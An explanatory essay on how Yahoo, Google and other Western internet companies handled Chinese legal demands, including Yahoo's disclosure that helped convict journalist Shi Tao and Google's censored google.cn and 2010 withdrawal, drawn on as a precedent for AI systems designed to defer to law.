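# Western internet companies under Chinese law, and what their record means for AI that defers to the law

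## What complying with local law means in China, and for an AI system

Since the early 2000s, several Western internet companies have done business in mainland China, including Yahoo, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Skype and Zoom. Chinese officials have asked them or their Chinese partners to identify the person behind an email account, omit pages from search results or remove apps from a store. The companies have mostly complied, usually saying that they must follow local law. Jerry Yang, a co-founder of Yahoo, said this at a forum in Hangzhou in September 2005, after a Chinese court had cited customer information from Yahoo in convicting a journalist. In China or anywhere else, he said, "we have to comply with local law". The remark appears in *Yahoo! Cited in Court Decision as Providing Evidence* (2005), a notice from the Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), a US government body.

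The local-law rule is that a company obeys the law of whatever country it operates in, regardless of what that law says. What a company must do under this rule depends on the law and on how officials use it. Legal scholars and AI developers have proposed that AI systems should also take the law as a guide to what they may do, so the record of Western internet companies in China is relevant to those proposals.

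### How a foreign service comes under Chinese law

When a company serves Chinese users from abroad and has no office, staff or servers in the mainland, the authorities' main way to act against it is to block its service. They do this with the Great Firewall, the system that filters foreign websites and services inside mainland China. It gives false answers when a browser looks up a site's numerical address, refuses traffic to listed addresses, inspects traffic for forbidden terms and cuts connections that contain them. *China*, a chapter of *Freedom on the Net 2025* by the US organisation Freedom House, puts the number of blocked domains in the thousands and describes a second, regional layer of blocking in Henan Province. Some users get round the system with a virtual private network (VPN), software that routes their traffic through another country.

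A company that wants to offer a dependable service in mainland China has to set up there, which requires an operating licence, often called an ICP licence (for "internet content provider"). The State Council, China's cabinet, set the rules in a 2000 decree, which DigiChina has translated as *Internet Information Service Management Measures*. Commercial services need a licence, while non-commercial ones need only file their details (Article 4). An applicant must have information-security measures in place (Article 6), and the telecoms authority has 60 days to decide (Article 7). Keeping the licence also depends on controlling content. Article 15 lists nine classes of forbidden information, and Article 16 requires a provider that finds any of it to stop transmitting it, keep a record and report it. The authority can cancel the licence of a commercial provider that breaks these rules (Articles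 20 and 23).

For a long time no foreign company could hold such a licence alone. The original investment rules, in CECC's *Provisions on the Administration of Telecommunications Enterprises with Foreign Investment*, defined a foreign-funded telecoms company as a joint venture with Chinese investors. A 2022 revision dropped that wording but kept the limits on foreign ownership. According to China Justice Observer's *China Eases Restrictions for Foreign-Invested Telecommunications Enterprises* (2022), foreigners could own up to 49% of a basic telecoms business and 50% of a "value-added" one, a category that includes internet services, "except as otherwise provided by the state".

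In April 2024 the state made an exception through a pilot programme in parts of Beijing, Shanghai, Hainan and Shenzhen. The law firm CMS's *China expands foreign investment in value-added telecommunications services through pilot programme* lists data centres, content delivery networks and internet access among the businesses that foreigners may now wholly own there. The list leaves out internet news, online publishing, audiovisual services and "internet cultural business", which together make up most of the services that carry speech. By June 2026 the ministry in charge had approved 166 foreign-invested companies under the pilot, according to the state newspaper China Daily's *China issues approvals to 166 foreign-invested enterprises for value-added telecom services* (2026).

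Most of the cases in the following chapters date from before this opening, when foreign services usually ran through a local partner, a Chinese company that was often a joint-venture co-owner or licensed operator. The law firm Simmons & Simmons explains in *China to lift foreign investment limit in value-added telecom services* that even Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business could only work with local companies.

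Operating inside China also puts a company's staff and machines within reach of the police. Yang reportedly told the Hangzhou forum that he would not put Yahoo or its employees at risk. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC 2023) warned American firms that China's security laws might compel their locally employed Chinese staff to help with intelligence work. This is a rival government's interpretation, but the statutes do allow penalties against individuals.

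### The main duties

The Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 June 2017. The national legislature amended it in October 2025, and the amended version has applied since 1 January 2026. The article numbers here follow that version, in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University. Most of them run two higher than in the original, so older accounts call the duty to assist the police Article 28 and the data-storage rule Article 37. The law covers "network operators", and Article 76 defines these so widely (owners and managers of networks, and providers of network services) that nearly any online business is one. Their main duties are:

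- to keep network logs for at least six months (Article 23);
- to obtain the true identity of anyone who uses a messaging or publishing service, and to refuse service to anyone who withholds it (Article 26);
- to give "technical support and assistance" to the police and state security agencies in lawful national-security work and criminal investigations (Article 30);
- for operators of "critical information infrastructure", to store personal information and important data in the mainland, and to pass a security assessment before sending any of it abroad (Article 39);
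- to stop, delete, record and report forbidden information from users (Article 49), and to do the same when the authorities order it (Article 52);
- for app stores and message carriers, to stop serving users who they know are distributing forbidden information or malicious programs (Article 50).

Articles 23, 26 and 30 work together. The company must collect real names and keep logs, so it already has the information when the police ask for it. Article 39 is narrower than accounts of it often suggest, because it applies only to critical infrastructure, but Article 33 lists "public telecommunications and information services" among the relevant fields and leaves the exact scope to the State Council. The law also has privacy rules. Article 44 forbids operators to pass on personal information without consent, and Article 47 requires officials to keep what they learn secret, but neither gives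 a company a procedure for contesting a police request.

The 2025 amendment raised the maximum fine for security failures from 1 million to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for operators of critical infrastructure and from 100,000 to 2 million yuan for other operators, according to Library of Congress' *China* (2026). These sums are small for companies the size of Apple or Microsoft. Article 69, on forbidden content, also lets the authorities close the website or app, revoke the licence, and personally fine the managers and staff responsible up to 1 million yuan. The amendment extended Article 77 from foreign attacks on China's critical infrastructure to any foreign activity that endangers the country's cybersecurity, with asset freezes where the consequences are severe. Under a new Article 20, the state is to support AI research and monitor its risks more closely. Separate rules govern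 generative AI services.

The law on state secrets is older, dating from 1988, and the legislature revised it in 2010 and 2024. The current text, the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), took effect on 1 May 2024. Article 5 requires every enterprise and citizen to guard state secrets. Article 13 defines them rather circularly. Its list includes secrets concerning major policy decisions, "national economic and social development", and science and technology, and ends with any other matter that the secrecy administration designates. Secrets of political parties can count too. *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (Ross, 2024) notes that the 2024 revision kept the original definition, with its broad range of topics. The law also explicitly requires internet operators to cooperate with investigations through steps such as stopping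 transmission, keeping records or deleting information, according to Baker McKenzie's *China further enhances state secrets protection*.

The statute that Western governments cite most often is the National People's Congress's *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to support and assist state intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies demand that help, and Article 28 allows up to fifteen days' detention for obstruction, with prosecution in serious cases. The legislature amended the law in 2018, according to China Justice Observer's *National Intelligence Law*. Article 8 of the *Counter-Espionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), as published by LexisNexis, imposes a similar duty to assist.

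The scope of the intelligence law is debatable. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, called its obligations "ill-defined and open-ended". A defender could point to Article 8, which requires intelligence work to follow the law and respect human rights, and to the words "in accordance with the law" in Article 7. These provisions limit the intelligence agencies only as far as someone outside them can enforce the limits.

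### What sets these duties apart

Democracies also make companies produce records for the police, delete illegal material and keep quiet about some investigations. One difference is what counts as an offence. Article 15 of the 2000 decree forbids information "harming national honour and interests" and the spreading of rumours. Article 13 of the Cybersecurity Law forbids using a network to endanger the nation's "security, reputation, or interests". Freedom House describes six activists who received sentences of 3 to 12 years for "subverting state power" after they organised an opposition party; the charges rested mainly on their online activity. A company that agrees to help with "criminal investigations" in China is agreeing to help with cases like this as well.

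The authorities' instructions are often secret or unclear. Yang said that the authorities did not tell Yahoo why they wanted the information, and CECC noted that journalists' groups and scholars could not establish what sort of "legal order" Yahoo had received. The law requires some of this secrecy. Criminal investigations are among the listed subjects of state secrets, so a company that publicly describes a request may be committing an offence. Instructions about content can be public but still give companies little guidance. In early 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced that platforms had removed more than a million items after the authorities urged them to clean up such problems as "advocating bad culture". That phrase is too vague to identify which posts to remove. Companies have to guess, which leads to self-censorship, in which they filter content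 themselves, often based on their own idea of what officials want.

A company that thinks an order is wrong also has few places to challenge it. Amnesty International, writing about Apple in China, noted that the company had appealed against a US court order to help the FBI get past an iPhone's security, but saw "few, if any, viable legal avenues" for a Chinese cloud operator to refuse a police request. The chief justice, Zhou Qiang, has dismissed judicial independence as an "erroneous Western ideal", AP reported. Metro's *China's top judge warns courts on judicial independence* gives the official justification, which is that China needs a different kind of legal system from the West's, one in which reform strengthens the Party's leadership. It also mentions reforms meant to free judges from local officials. These might help in a dispute with a county government, but much less in one with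 state security. Article 27 of the intelligence law gives everyone a right to complain about abuses, but the complaint goes to the authorities.

### Five kinds of demand

The demands on companies in these cases fall into five kinds. The table lists the closest provisions in the current Cybersecurity Law, though some of the cases predate the law.

| Demand | What the company does | Nearest provision | Example |
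|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a user | Gives the police the name, address or log-in records behind an account | Articles 26 and 30 | Yahoo |
| Filter content | Leaves forbidden material out of results, or deletes it | Articles 49 and 52 | Google, Microsoft |
| Remove a tool | Takes an app out of its store | Article 50 | Apple (VPN apps) |
| Hand over custody of data | Moves stored data, and sometimes the encryption keys that make it readable, to the mainland or to a local partner | Article 39 | Apple (iCloud) |
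| Close an account | Suspends a user or ends the service to them | Article 50 | Zoom |

Identifying a user to the authorities affects one person, and the company cannot undo it. Filtering affects every user slightly, often without their knowledge, and the company can switch it off. Removing a VPN app has a larger effect than removing one app suggests, because it let users get around all the other filters. Transferring custody of user data may disclose nothing at first, but it changes which officials can later compel disclosure, and from whom. Closing an account cuts a speaker off from their audience, and either may live outside China.

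### Deference in an AI system

An AI system defers to an authority when it is designed to accept that authority's rules or orders as settling what it does. A chatbot that defers to local law in this sense avoids a subject when a valid legal order requires it to, even if its other training would have produced an answer. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that uses legal rules, methods and concepts to decide how AI systems should behave. One branch of this research would have systems comply with legal rules "developed through legitimate institutions and processes" as a minimum standard, with other safeguards added. Which country's rules a system should follow is an open design choice. The options include the country where the system operates, where its servers are, where the developer, deployer or user is, and where the people affected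 live. A related proposal, law-following AI, concerns agents that refuse to act illegally even when their owners order them to.

Companies that followed a local-law rule are a precedent because they worked much as a deferential AI system would. They received a request, checked the paperwork and acted. Yang said that when Yahoo was given proper documentation and court orders, it supplied what its privacy policy and the local rules allowed, without knowing the purpose. The companies also had to decide whose law applied when their users, servers and head offices were in different countries. The parallel is imperfect. Police could detain the companies' employees, officials could revoke their licences, and their managers could change their minds, as Google's did in 2010. An AI model has no employees or licence of its own, though its developer may have both, and every copy of a model would bring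 the same disposition to every conversation at once.

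## Yahoo and the identification of Shi Tao

Jerry Yang's remark in Hangzhou about complying with local law concerned Shi Tao, a journalist whom a court in Hunan Province had sentenced to ten years in prison that April. The case is unusually well documented. The public record includes the notice that state security officers gave Yahoo, parts of the verdict, two Hong Kong decisions and the sworn testimony of Yahoo's executives.

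### From the directive to the prison sentence

In April 2004 Shi worked at Contemporary Business News, a newspaper in Changsha. In a statement reprinted in *The Case of Shi Tao (师涛)* (2005), the state news agency Xinhua said that the newspaper's editorial board heard the main contents of an important document at an internal meeting that month. This was Document No. 11 of 2004, a notice on "stabilizing work" from the central offices of the Communist Party and the State Council. The fifteenth anniversary of the killings around Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989 was about six weeks away.

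Shi took notes, and the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Shi Tao's e-mail* (2005) gives them in translation. They list threats the document identified, including overseas democracy activists preparing to mark the anniversary, the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, and "mass events" such as protests over demolished housing. The media were never to say anything out of line with central government policy. Anyone who noticed contacts between overseas activists and mainland journalists was to report them immediately.

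At about 11:32 pm on 20 April, alone in the office, Shi went online over a telephone line and sent the notes from his Yahoo account to a democracy website run from abroad. The site published them under the name "198964", the date of the crackdown. The notes were his own summary of the directive, though later accounts often say he forwarded the directive itself.

Hong Kong's privacy commissioner investigated what happened next. Woo (2007), in *The Disclosure of Email Subscriber's Personal Data by Email Service Provider*, set out the sequence as Yahoo described it:

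1. Some time before 22 April, the State Security Bureau emailed Yahoo China to demand the user's details. Yahoo China asked for a formal order.
2. On 22 April the bureau delivered one by hand, with the seal of its Beijing branch.
3. Yahoo China's lawyers checked the order and concluded that the law obliged them to comply.
4. Customer care staff retrieved the data from servers in mainland China.
5. The lawyers compared the data with the order, stamped the documents with the company seal and released them, on or about the same day.
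6. The bureau later came back for more, and customer care staff supplied it under the same order.

The Beijing State Security Bureau's order, translated into English as *Notice of Evidence Collection* (2004), is a few lines long. In it, the Bureau asked for the account's registration information, all login times with their IP addresses, and "relevant email content" since 22 February. Yahoo confirmed to Woo that it had supplied registration information, login records and "certain email contents".

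Seven months later, on 24 November 2004, security police took Shi from his home in Taiyuan back to Changsha, in another province. Human Rights Watch's *Details of Shi Tao's case* describes the trial, at which he did not deny sending the notes. His lawyer argued that they had done no serious damage to national security. The court rejected this and on 27 April 2005 sentenced him to ten years, the top of the normal range for supplying state secrets abroad. He appealed, saying that he had not known the document was secret, and lost on 2 June. He left prison in August 2013, about fifteen months early.

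### How an IP address and a time identify a person

An IP address is a number that lets a computer exchange data with others on the internet. The internet provider assigns it and may assign a different one each time the computer connects, so the number alone does not identify anyone. Given the number and an exact time, the provider can look up which subscriber had it. The Administrative Appeals Board's *Administrative Appeal No. 16 of 2007* (2007), a Hong Kong decision on a complaint by Shi, quotes an earlier judgment that explains this method, which record companies in that case had used to trace people who shared music files.

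Identifying an email user usually takes two sets of records. The email provider's records show which IP address logged in to an account and when, and the internet access provider's records show whose connection it was. In Shi's case, the address 218.76.8.201 and the time 11:32:17 pm led to a telephone line at the newspaper's office. The verdict credits this whole match to "Yahoo! Holdings (Hong Kong) Ltd". But an access provider would normally hold the telephone numbers and street addresses, so the court may have attributed information from two sources to Yahoo alone. Woo found the verdict inconclusive on how much had come from Yahoo.

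The match led to an office, but investigators still had to connect the office to Shi. The Administrative Appeals Board thought this a large gap, since anyone with access to the computer could have sent the email. Shi's lawyer in Hong Kong, Albert Ho, argued that it would not be hard to find out who had been using that computer at that hour. Ho's version is more convincing as a description of police work, because investigators could ask who had heard the document discussed and who had stayed late.

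Yahoo's data may have confirmed an existing suspicion. The bureau already had the email address when it approached Yahoo, and Yahoo China did not know whether the bureau also had a name. The court relied on Shi's written confession as well as Yahoo's data. Yahoo said the account was not registered in Shi's name. If so, the log-in records would have been more useful to the police than the registration form.

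### Which company held the data

Four companies had a part in Yahoo China at the time, according to the corporate documents that Woo obtained.

| Company | Role in April 2004 |
|---|---|
| Yahoo! Inc. (California) | Ultimate owner; the lawyers in Beijing reported up to its legal department |
| Yahoo! Holdings (Hong Kong) | Owned the Yahoo China website; the order was addressed to its Beijing office, and its seal went on the reply |
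| Beijing Yahoo! Consulting and Service Company | Wholly owned mainland subsidiary of the Hong Kong company; helped to run the website |
| Peking University Founder Group | Local partner; held the operating licence |

The Beijing operation held the data on mainland servers that the Hong Kong staff could not access, but the Hong Kong company owned the business and was legally responsible for it. In October 2005 the company announced that the Chinese authorities had "never contacted Yahoo! Hong Kong" for user information. That may have been true of the team that ran the Hong Kong website, but the bureau had addressed its order to the company's Beijing office.

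The location of the data determined which police could demand it. The company told Woo that its Hong Kong website answered only to Hong Kong law enforcement, and released the contents of emails only on a search warrant from a Hong Kong court. Shi's actions were not a crime in Hong Kong. If his account had been on the Hong Kong service, the company could have refused the bureau on legal grounds, and the staff responsible would have been outside the bureau's jurisdiction.

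Ownership mattered because Shi complained under Hong Kong's privacy law. Woo found no breach, mainly because nobody had proved that the data identified Shi personally, and because the Hong Kong company had lost control of the disclosure when mainland law compelled it. In November 2007 the Administrative Appeals Board dismissed Shi's appeal but rejected the second reason. It held that acting under legal compulsion did not remove the company's control, and that "clearly Beijing Yahoo! chose to disclose the information". This corrects the way companies describe the local-law rule, because Yahoo still decided to comply, even though the order made refusal difficult. The board also held that Shi had consented to the disclosure when he accepted Yahoo's terms of service, which allowed disclosure "in accordance with legal procedure".

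Chinese secrecy law also affected the outcome. Yahoo would not give Woo the order, the correspondence or the account's registration details, because its mainland lawyer had advised that these might be state secrets and that a company in doubt must treat them as secret. Woo accepted that Yahoo's fear was genuine and did not compel it to produce them. Shi then lost partly because he could not prove what the registration record contained. He was in prison, and Yahoo would not produce the record.

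### What Yahoo knew

On 15 February 2006 Michael Callahan, Yahoo's general counsel, told two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives that when Yahoo China had to provide the information, "we had no information about the nature of the investigation". On 25 July 2007 the Dui Hua Foundation, a human rights group in San Francisco, published a translation of the order, which a Chinese-language website had posted. According to the order, the bureau was investigating suspected "illegal provision of state secrets to foreign entities". Joshua Rosenzweig, the foundation's research manager, concluded in *Police Document Sheds Additional Light on Shi Tao Case* (2007) that the Beijing office had known at least the general nature of the alleged crime. Yang was also wrong when he said in Hangzhou that the authorities did not tell Yahoo what they were looking for.

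The House Foreign Affairs Committee recalled Callahan, together with Yang, on 6 November 2007 (transcript published as *Yahoo! Inc.'s Provision of False Information to Congress*, 2008). Callahan said that he had never seen the order before he testified. A lawyer on the team that briefed him had it, but judged that the reference to state secrets added nothing material. Callahan discovered the wording in October 2006, while reviewing Yahoo's reply to the Hong Kong inquiry, but did not think to tell Congress. He apologised for this but denied hiding anything, and some evidence supported him. Yahoo had given the wording to the Hong Kong commissioner in a sworn statement, and Woo's report had published it in March 2007, four months before Dui Hua released the order. The committee's chairman, Tom Lantos, called the company's conduct "inexcusably negligent behavior at best and deliberately deceptive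 behavior at worst".

The larger disagreement was about what a lawyer in Beijing in 2004 would have inferred from the words "state secrets". Callahan argued that a lawyer could infer very little. The law covers military, economic and scientific information as well as politics, and the order did not give a name or mention a journalist or dissident. Lantos and his colleague Chris Smith replied that the charge was a standard one against dissidents, and that anyone working in China would know it. Both sides relied on the breadth of the law, which makes the phrase poor evidence that any one case is political. It also means that a company that hands over data in every state secrets case can expect some of those cases to be political.

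There were other clues that the case was political. Congressman David Wu pointed out that the order came from the State Security Bureau, which he compared to the KGB, and not from the ordinary police. Yahoo also handed over the contents of some emails. It never told Woo which ones, but if they included the message of 20 April, the file that Yahoo's own lawyers approved contained the evidence that the case was political. The order was only a few lines long and included both the agency and the charge, so a lawyer, or an AI agent processing such requests, could have spotted them without much interpretation.

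Yahoo's earlier cases are stronger evidence. The Dui Hua Foundation's *More Evidence Emerges on Yahoo's Role in Chinese Internet Cases* (2007) describes two notices that the same bureau gave the same office in April and August 2002, about accounts used by Wang Xiaoning. Both gave the suspected offence as "inciting subversion", which is clearly a political crime. Yahoo's office appears to have answered the August notice the same day. Wang had called for multi-party elections in an online newsletter, and in September 2003 a Beijing court sentenced him to ten years in prison, using his emails as evidence. Court documents show that Yahoo supplied account information in two more subversion cases. Jiang Lijun was sentenced to four years in November 2003, and Li Zhi to eight years that December.

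All three convictions came before the order about Shi. Yahoo's Beijing lawyers may not have followed what happened to the people they had identified, and Callahan said that headquarters did not receive the details of such requests. But the company had already received at least two notices that named a political offence. Callahan and Yang may well not have known this, but their ignorance depended on a reporting system that kept such details in Beijing. Smith made roughly this point when he said that it was one thing not to know and another "to choose not to know".

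### Yahoo's defence

Yahoo's best argument is that refusing would have endangered its staff. Callahan said in his written statement that he could not tell employees in China to refuse lawful demands and "put their own freedom at risk", even where he thought the law too broad. The danger had a basis in law. Article 277 of the Criminal Law punishes obstruction of state security officers with up to three years in prison, and Article 18 of the State Security Law of the time provided that citizens and organisations "may not refuse" information to an investigation. Woo consulted two experts on mainland law, who disagreed on whether refusing to hand over evidence counts as obstruction but agreed that the company had a duty to provide it. Woo's report cites no employee prosecuted for refusing, but this is weak reassurance because it may only mean that nobody had refused.

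Neither executive suggested that the Beijing staff could have been heroes, and it is hard to see why they should have been. They had not decided where Yahoo kept its data, and a manager in California who told them to refuse would have risked their liberty, not his own. For these reasons, the decision to comply on 22 April 2004, taken by itself, is hard to condemn.

This argument justifies less than Yahoo used it to justify, however. Ho listed other ways the company could have responded to the order, such as asking a Chinese court whether the bureau's material supported it, or hiring lawyers to challenge its legality. These would probably have failed, since China offers few ways to contest a state security request, but they might have gained some time. More importantly, the staff were in danger because Yahoo had earlier put the servers in the mainland and given employees there access to the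 accounts and authority to release them. Callahan more or less conceded this at the hearing when he said that, for new markets such as Vietnam, Yahoo was looking for ways to separate the data or arrange its legal structure so that local police could not reach it. If that was feasible in 2007, at least some of it should have been feasible in China. It might have made the service slower or lost Yahoo its licence, but those are commercial concerns, separate from the safety of employees.

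Yahoo also argued that a company cannot judge the merits of each request. "Not everything is knowable", Yang told the committee. Users often register under false names, an order may not name a suspect, and police everywhere use the same paperwork to investigate real crimes. Callahan said that Yahoo also gave information to the US Department of Justice when the legal process was in order. Yahoo China did turn down the bureau's first, informal email.

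This is right about the facts behind a request, which Yahoo could not have investigated, but it is less convincing about the information in the order itself. Yahoo could have sent every order that cited state secrets or subversion to a senior lawyer outside China without investigating anyone. Lantos complained that no mechanism for such a review existed. A lawyer in California who recognised a political case would still have had to choose between protecting the user and protecting the staff in Beijing, because the data was there. The main benefit of review would have been that Yahoo learned in 2002 what its Chinese service was being used for, while it could still change how it stored the data or what it collected.

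By the time of the hearing, Yahoo had given up that option. In October 2005 it had transferred Yahoo China to the Chinese company Alibaba for a stake of about 40%. Committee members asked what would happen if the same request arrived now. Callahan answered that Alibaba would decide and Yahoo would not even learn of the request. Yang pointed to a code of conduct that Yahoo was negotiating with other companies and human rights groups. That effort became the Global Network Initiative.

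### The settlement and the fund

Shi's mother, Gao Qinsheng, and Wang's wife, Yu Ling, sat behind the two executives at the hearing. Yang apologised to the families, and he and Callahan turned and bowed to Shi's mother, according to the Dui Hua Foundation. Lantos then established that Yahoo had never contacted Shi's family, although he had asked about this in February 2006. He later told the two men, "while technologically and financially you are giants, morally you are pygmies". Another member then asked why Yahoo was reluctant to help the family, and Callahan said that direct help might backfire. He understood that the authorities had moved Shi to a prison much farther from his family after Shi won a journalism award.

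Wang, Yu and Shi were already suing Yahoo in a federal court in California. They sued under the Torture Victim Protection Act and the Alien Tort Statute, which allow suits in US courts over some abuses committed abroad, according to JURIST's *Yahoo! settles lawsuit brought by China journalists for abetting torture* (2007). Yahoo settled a week after the hearing. The families' lawyer told the Los Angeles Times, in *Yahoo to pay Chinese families*, that talks began in earnest only in the week of the hearing. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Yahoo lawsuit re China*, Yahoo agreed to pay the plaintiffs' legal costs and set up a fund for imprisoned dissidents, but the exact terms remained confidential. Because the parties settled, the court never decided whether obeying Chinese law was a defence.

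Yahoo put $17.3 million into the fund and chose the Laogai Research Foundation to run it. The foundation was a non-profit led by Harry Wu, who had spent about twenty years in Chinese labour camps. Courthouse News' *Chinese Couple Say They Were Extorted After Settling With Yahoo!* reported that Wang and Yu sued Wu while Wang was still in prison, alleging that he had extorted millions of dollars from them. The plaintiffs in a 2017 lawsuit alleged that only $700,000 had gone to help jailed dissidents, and that Yahoo had breached a legal duty to make sure the money was properly used (Fortune, 2017). They called the original settlement "window-dressing". Yahoo declined to comment on the litigation.

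That case ended in 2025 with a $5.425 million settlement, a little under a third of what Yahoo had first put into the original fund. Slashdot's *Yahoo Will Give Millions To a Settlement Fund For Chinese Dissidents*, quoting an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the fund spent less than $650,000, or about 4% of the total, on dissidents.

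## Google's censored search engine and its withdrawal in 2010

Google opened a censored search engine, google.cn, in late January 2006. In February, its vice president for global communications, Elliot Schrage, testified before Congress on the same panel as Yahoo's Michael Callahan. Google had designed google.cn to censor search results but not to store personal data in China that the police could demand. In 2010 it stopped censoring and moved its Chinese search service to Hong Kong. Few Western companies have adopted a rule of following local law in China and then given it up.

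### Why Google moved inside the firewall

Google began offering Chinese-language search from servers abroad in 2000. It had no mainland office or licence, so the Great Firewall did the filtering. A user in Shanghai who searched for "human rights in China" could see a link to the website of a New York group of that name, but the link led to an error page. In September 2002 the authorities blocked Google completely for about two weeks, and the company never found out why.

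Service stayed poor after that. Schrage (2006), in *Testimony of Google Inc*, told Congress that google.com was unreachable about 10% of the time and its pages took more than seven times as long to download as those of Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine. He blamed filtering at China's international gateways, which all of Google's traffic had to cross. Baidu's market share had risen from 2.5% in 2003 to 46% in 2005, while Google's had fallen below 30%. Schrage acknowledged that Baidu had also improved and advertised heavily, but he thought Google's slowness was the main cause of the shift. Outsiders could not check this, because Google did not release its full data on access.

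The firewall thus put commercial pressure on foreign companies as well as blocking pages, because a service that stayed outside China was slower than rivals that took a licence and filtered their own results. In *Google in China*, the company's announcement of google.cn, McLaughlin (2006) conceded that filtering compromised Google's mission but argued that failing to serve a fifth of the world's population compromised it far more. Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, said the company had used an "evil scale" and judged staying out to be worse.

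### How Google compiled the blocked list

Google received its licence in December 2005. Schrage told the U.S. House of Representatives that the authorities would not have granted it unless Google agreed to restrict content. As he understood it, the licence referred to the laws Google had to obey but did not specify what to block. The government did not supply a list either, so Google's staff made one. They programmed a computer in China to request foreign websites one after another, and added any site the firewall blocked to the list. They also compared their results with those of other search engines in China.

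Google's censorship list for google.cn contained thousands of keywords and web addresses, according to Human Rights Watch's *How Multinational Internet Companies assist Government Censorship in China*, published in August 2006. Google removed some sites from google.cn altogether, including Human Rights Watch's own. Some searches for sensitive keywords returned nothing, and others returned a filtered page with a notice, according to the Internet Governance Project, an academic research group.

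Filtering also skewed the results that remained. The first page of results for Falun Gong contained only sites hostile to it. In a statement for the House record, the International Campaign for Tibet cited a newspaper's test of an image search for the Dalai Lama. Google.cn returned 161 pictures, only one of which showed the current Dalai Lama, and it dated from before his exile in 1959.

Jim Leach, one of the hearing's two chairmen, was astonished by the way Google had made its list. He said it made the company "a functionary of the Chinese Government", and that Google had studied and adopted "worst practices". He also asked whether Google had checked that the law it was obeying fit China's constitution, which promises freedom of expression. Schrage did not know what legal analysis the company had done.

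Leach's question showed that Google's method did not match its stated policy of complying with Chinese law. Google had copied the firewall's behaviour, which is only indirect evidence of what the law requires. In his written testimony, Schrage described the filtering as "diverse and sometimes inconsistent", because each internet provider ran its own. If a provider blocked a site by mistake, or because an official disliked it, Google's test would record the site as illegal. In Google's defence, the law was too vague to turn directly into a list of what to block, and copying the firewall may have removed less than guessing would have. Human Rights Watch found that google.cn censored less than the Chinese search engines of Yahoo and Microsoft.

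### The three safeguards

Google promised to tell users when it had removed results, to keep personal data out of China and to leave google.com unfiltered.

Google displayed a notice at the bottom of the page that read, "These search results are not complete, in accordance with Chinese laws and regulations." It never asked officials for permission to do so. The company said it did the same in France and Germany, but Human Rights Watch pointed out that users there learned how many results were missing and could follow a link to the legal request. In China, Google often had no request to show because it had inferred the rule itself. Even so, the notice raised the standard of disclosure in the market. In *Google's New Approach*, Villeneuve (2010) recalled finding in an earlier comparison that Yahoo, Microsoft and Baidu had all followed Google to some extent in disclosing their filtering.

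Schrage also estimated that filtering would affect fewer than 2% of searches. Callahan had testified that people in China made more than 400 million searches a day. If Google handled a quarter of them, 2% would be two million searches a day, concentrated on the subjects where the government most wanted to control what people knew.

Google's decision to keep Gmail and the blogging service Blogger off Chinese servers was probably the most valuable of the three. The Beijing police could not obtain a Gmail user's messages by delivering an order to a local office, as they had with Yahoo. Schrage told the House that Google kept no personally identifiable information in China. When Tom Lantos asked whether Google had contacted the families of people its service had harmed, Schrage replied that Google did not offer a service that put anyone in that position.

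The third safeguard depended on the authorities, because they could block google.com. Some Chinese bloggers feared that google.cn would make a block easier, since users would still have some version of Google. In late May and early June 2006, around the anniversary of the Tiananmen killings, users in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou reported that google.com was consistently unreachable while google.cn worked normally. The block ended by 9 June. That month Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told reporters that most of Google's users in China still used google.com, and that "perhaps now the principled approach makes more sense".

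### What officials asked for between 2006 and 2009

Over the next three years, officials extended their demands from google.cn to Google's services outside China. *In the Plex* (2011), Steven Levy's history of the company, describes how officials pressed Google around the time of the 2008 Beijing Olympics to censor the Chinese-language version of google.com, which Google refused to do.

In May 2009 the US embassy in Beijing reported a similar dispute in a cable that WikiLeaks later released. According to the cable, Li Changchun, the Politburo member in charge of propaganda, had discovered that he could search google.com in Chinese and that a search for his name returned criticism of him. Officials wanted Google to remove the link to google.com from google.cn, and Google again refused. In June a government-backed body that collected complaints about online content accused Google of spreading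 pornography, and officials told the company to suspend searches of foreign pages and search suggestions.

The authorities also blocked YouTube, which Google owned, in March 2009, and Facebook and Twitter in the following months. Google later listed these blocks, and those on Blogger and Google Docs, among its reasons for no longer censoring its search results.

Most of this evidence comes from Google or from people it spoke to, and the Chinese government has not published its side. If the accounts are right, officials were trying to remove one of the conditions Google had used to justify google.cn in 2006. Google had offered to obey Chinese law on a Chinese site, but that offer left open how far the law reached.

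### The withdrawal, from December 2009 to July 2010

In mid-December 2009 Google discovered that intruders had entered its corporate network and stolen intellectual property. The security company McAfee named the attack Operation Aurora. According to ITPro's *Timeline*, the attackers tricked employees into clicking a link to a website that secretly installed malicious software. They also targeted at least twenty other large companies. Krebs on Security's *Hack Against Google Prompts Search Giant to Stop Censoring Chinese Search Results* (2010) reports that Adobe learned on 2 January of a coordinated attack on its own network and those of other companies.

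Google disclosed the attack on 12 January in Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), signed by its chief legal officer, David Drummond. He described two different problems with Gmail, which are easy to confuse:

- The intruders in Google's network had tried to reach the accounts of Chinese human rights activists. They appeared to have got into only two, where they saw details such as the creation date and a subject line, but no message contents.
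- Separately, other people had been routinely reading the accounts of dozens of activists in the United States, China and Europe. They had probably stolen passwords with fake messages or put malicious software on the activists' own computers. This did not involve a breach of Google.

Drummond then announced that Google was "no longer willing to continue censoring our results on Google.cn". The company planned to discuss with the Chinese government whether it could legally run an unfiltered search engine, and accepted that it might have to close Google.cn and perhaps its Chinese offices. The government called the claim that the attack came from China "groundless".

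Google kept censoring results during the talks, which lasted about ten weeks and failed. Drummond said officials had been "crystal clear" that self-censorship was "a non-negotiable legal requirement". On 22 March Google stopped filtering and began redirecting visitors from google.cn to google.com.hk, which provided uncensored results from servers in Hong Kong, in the simplified characters used on the mainland. It called this "entirely legal". An official at the State Council Information Office told Xinhua that Google had broken the written promise it made on entering the market and was "totally wrong".

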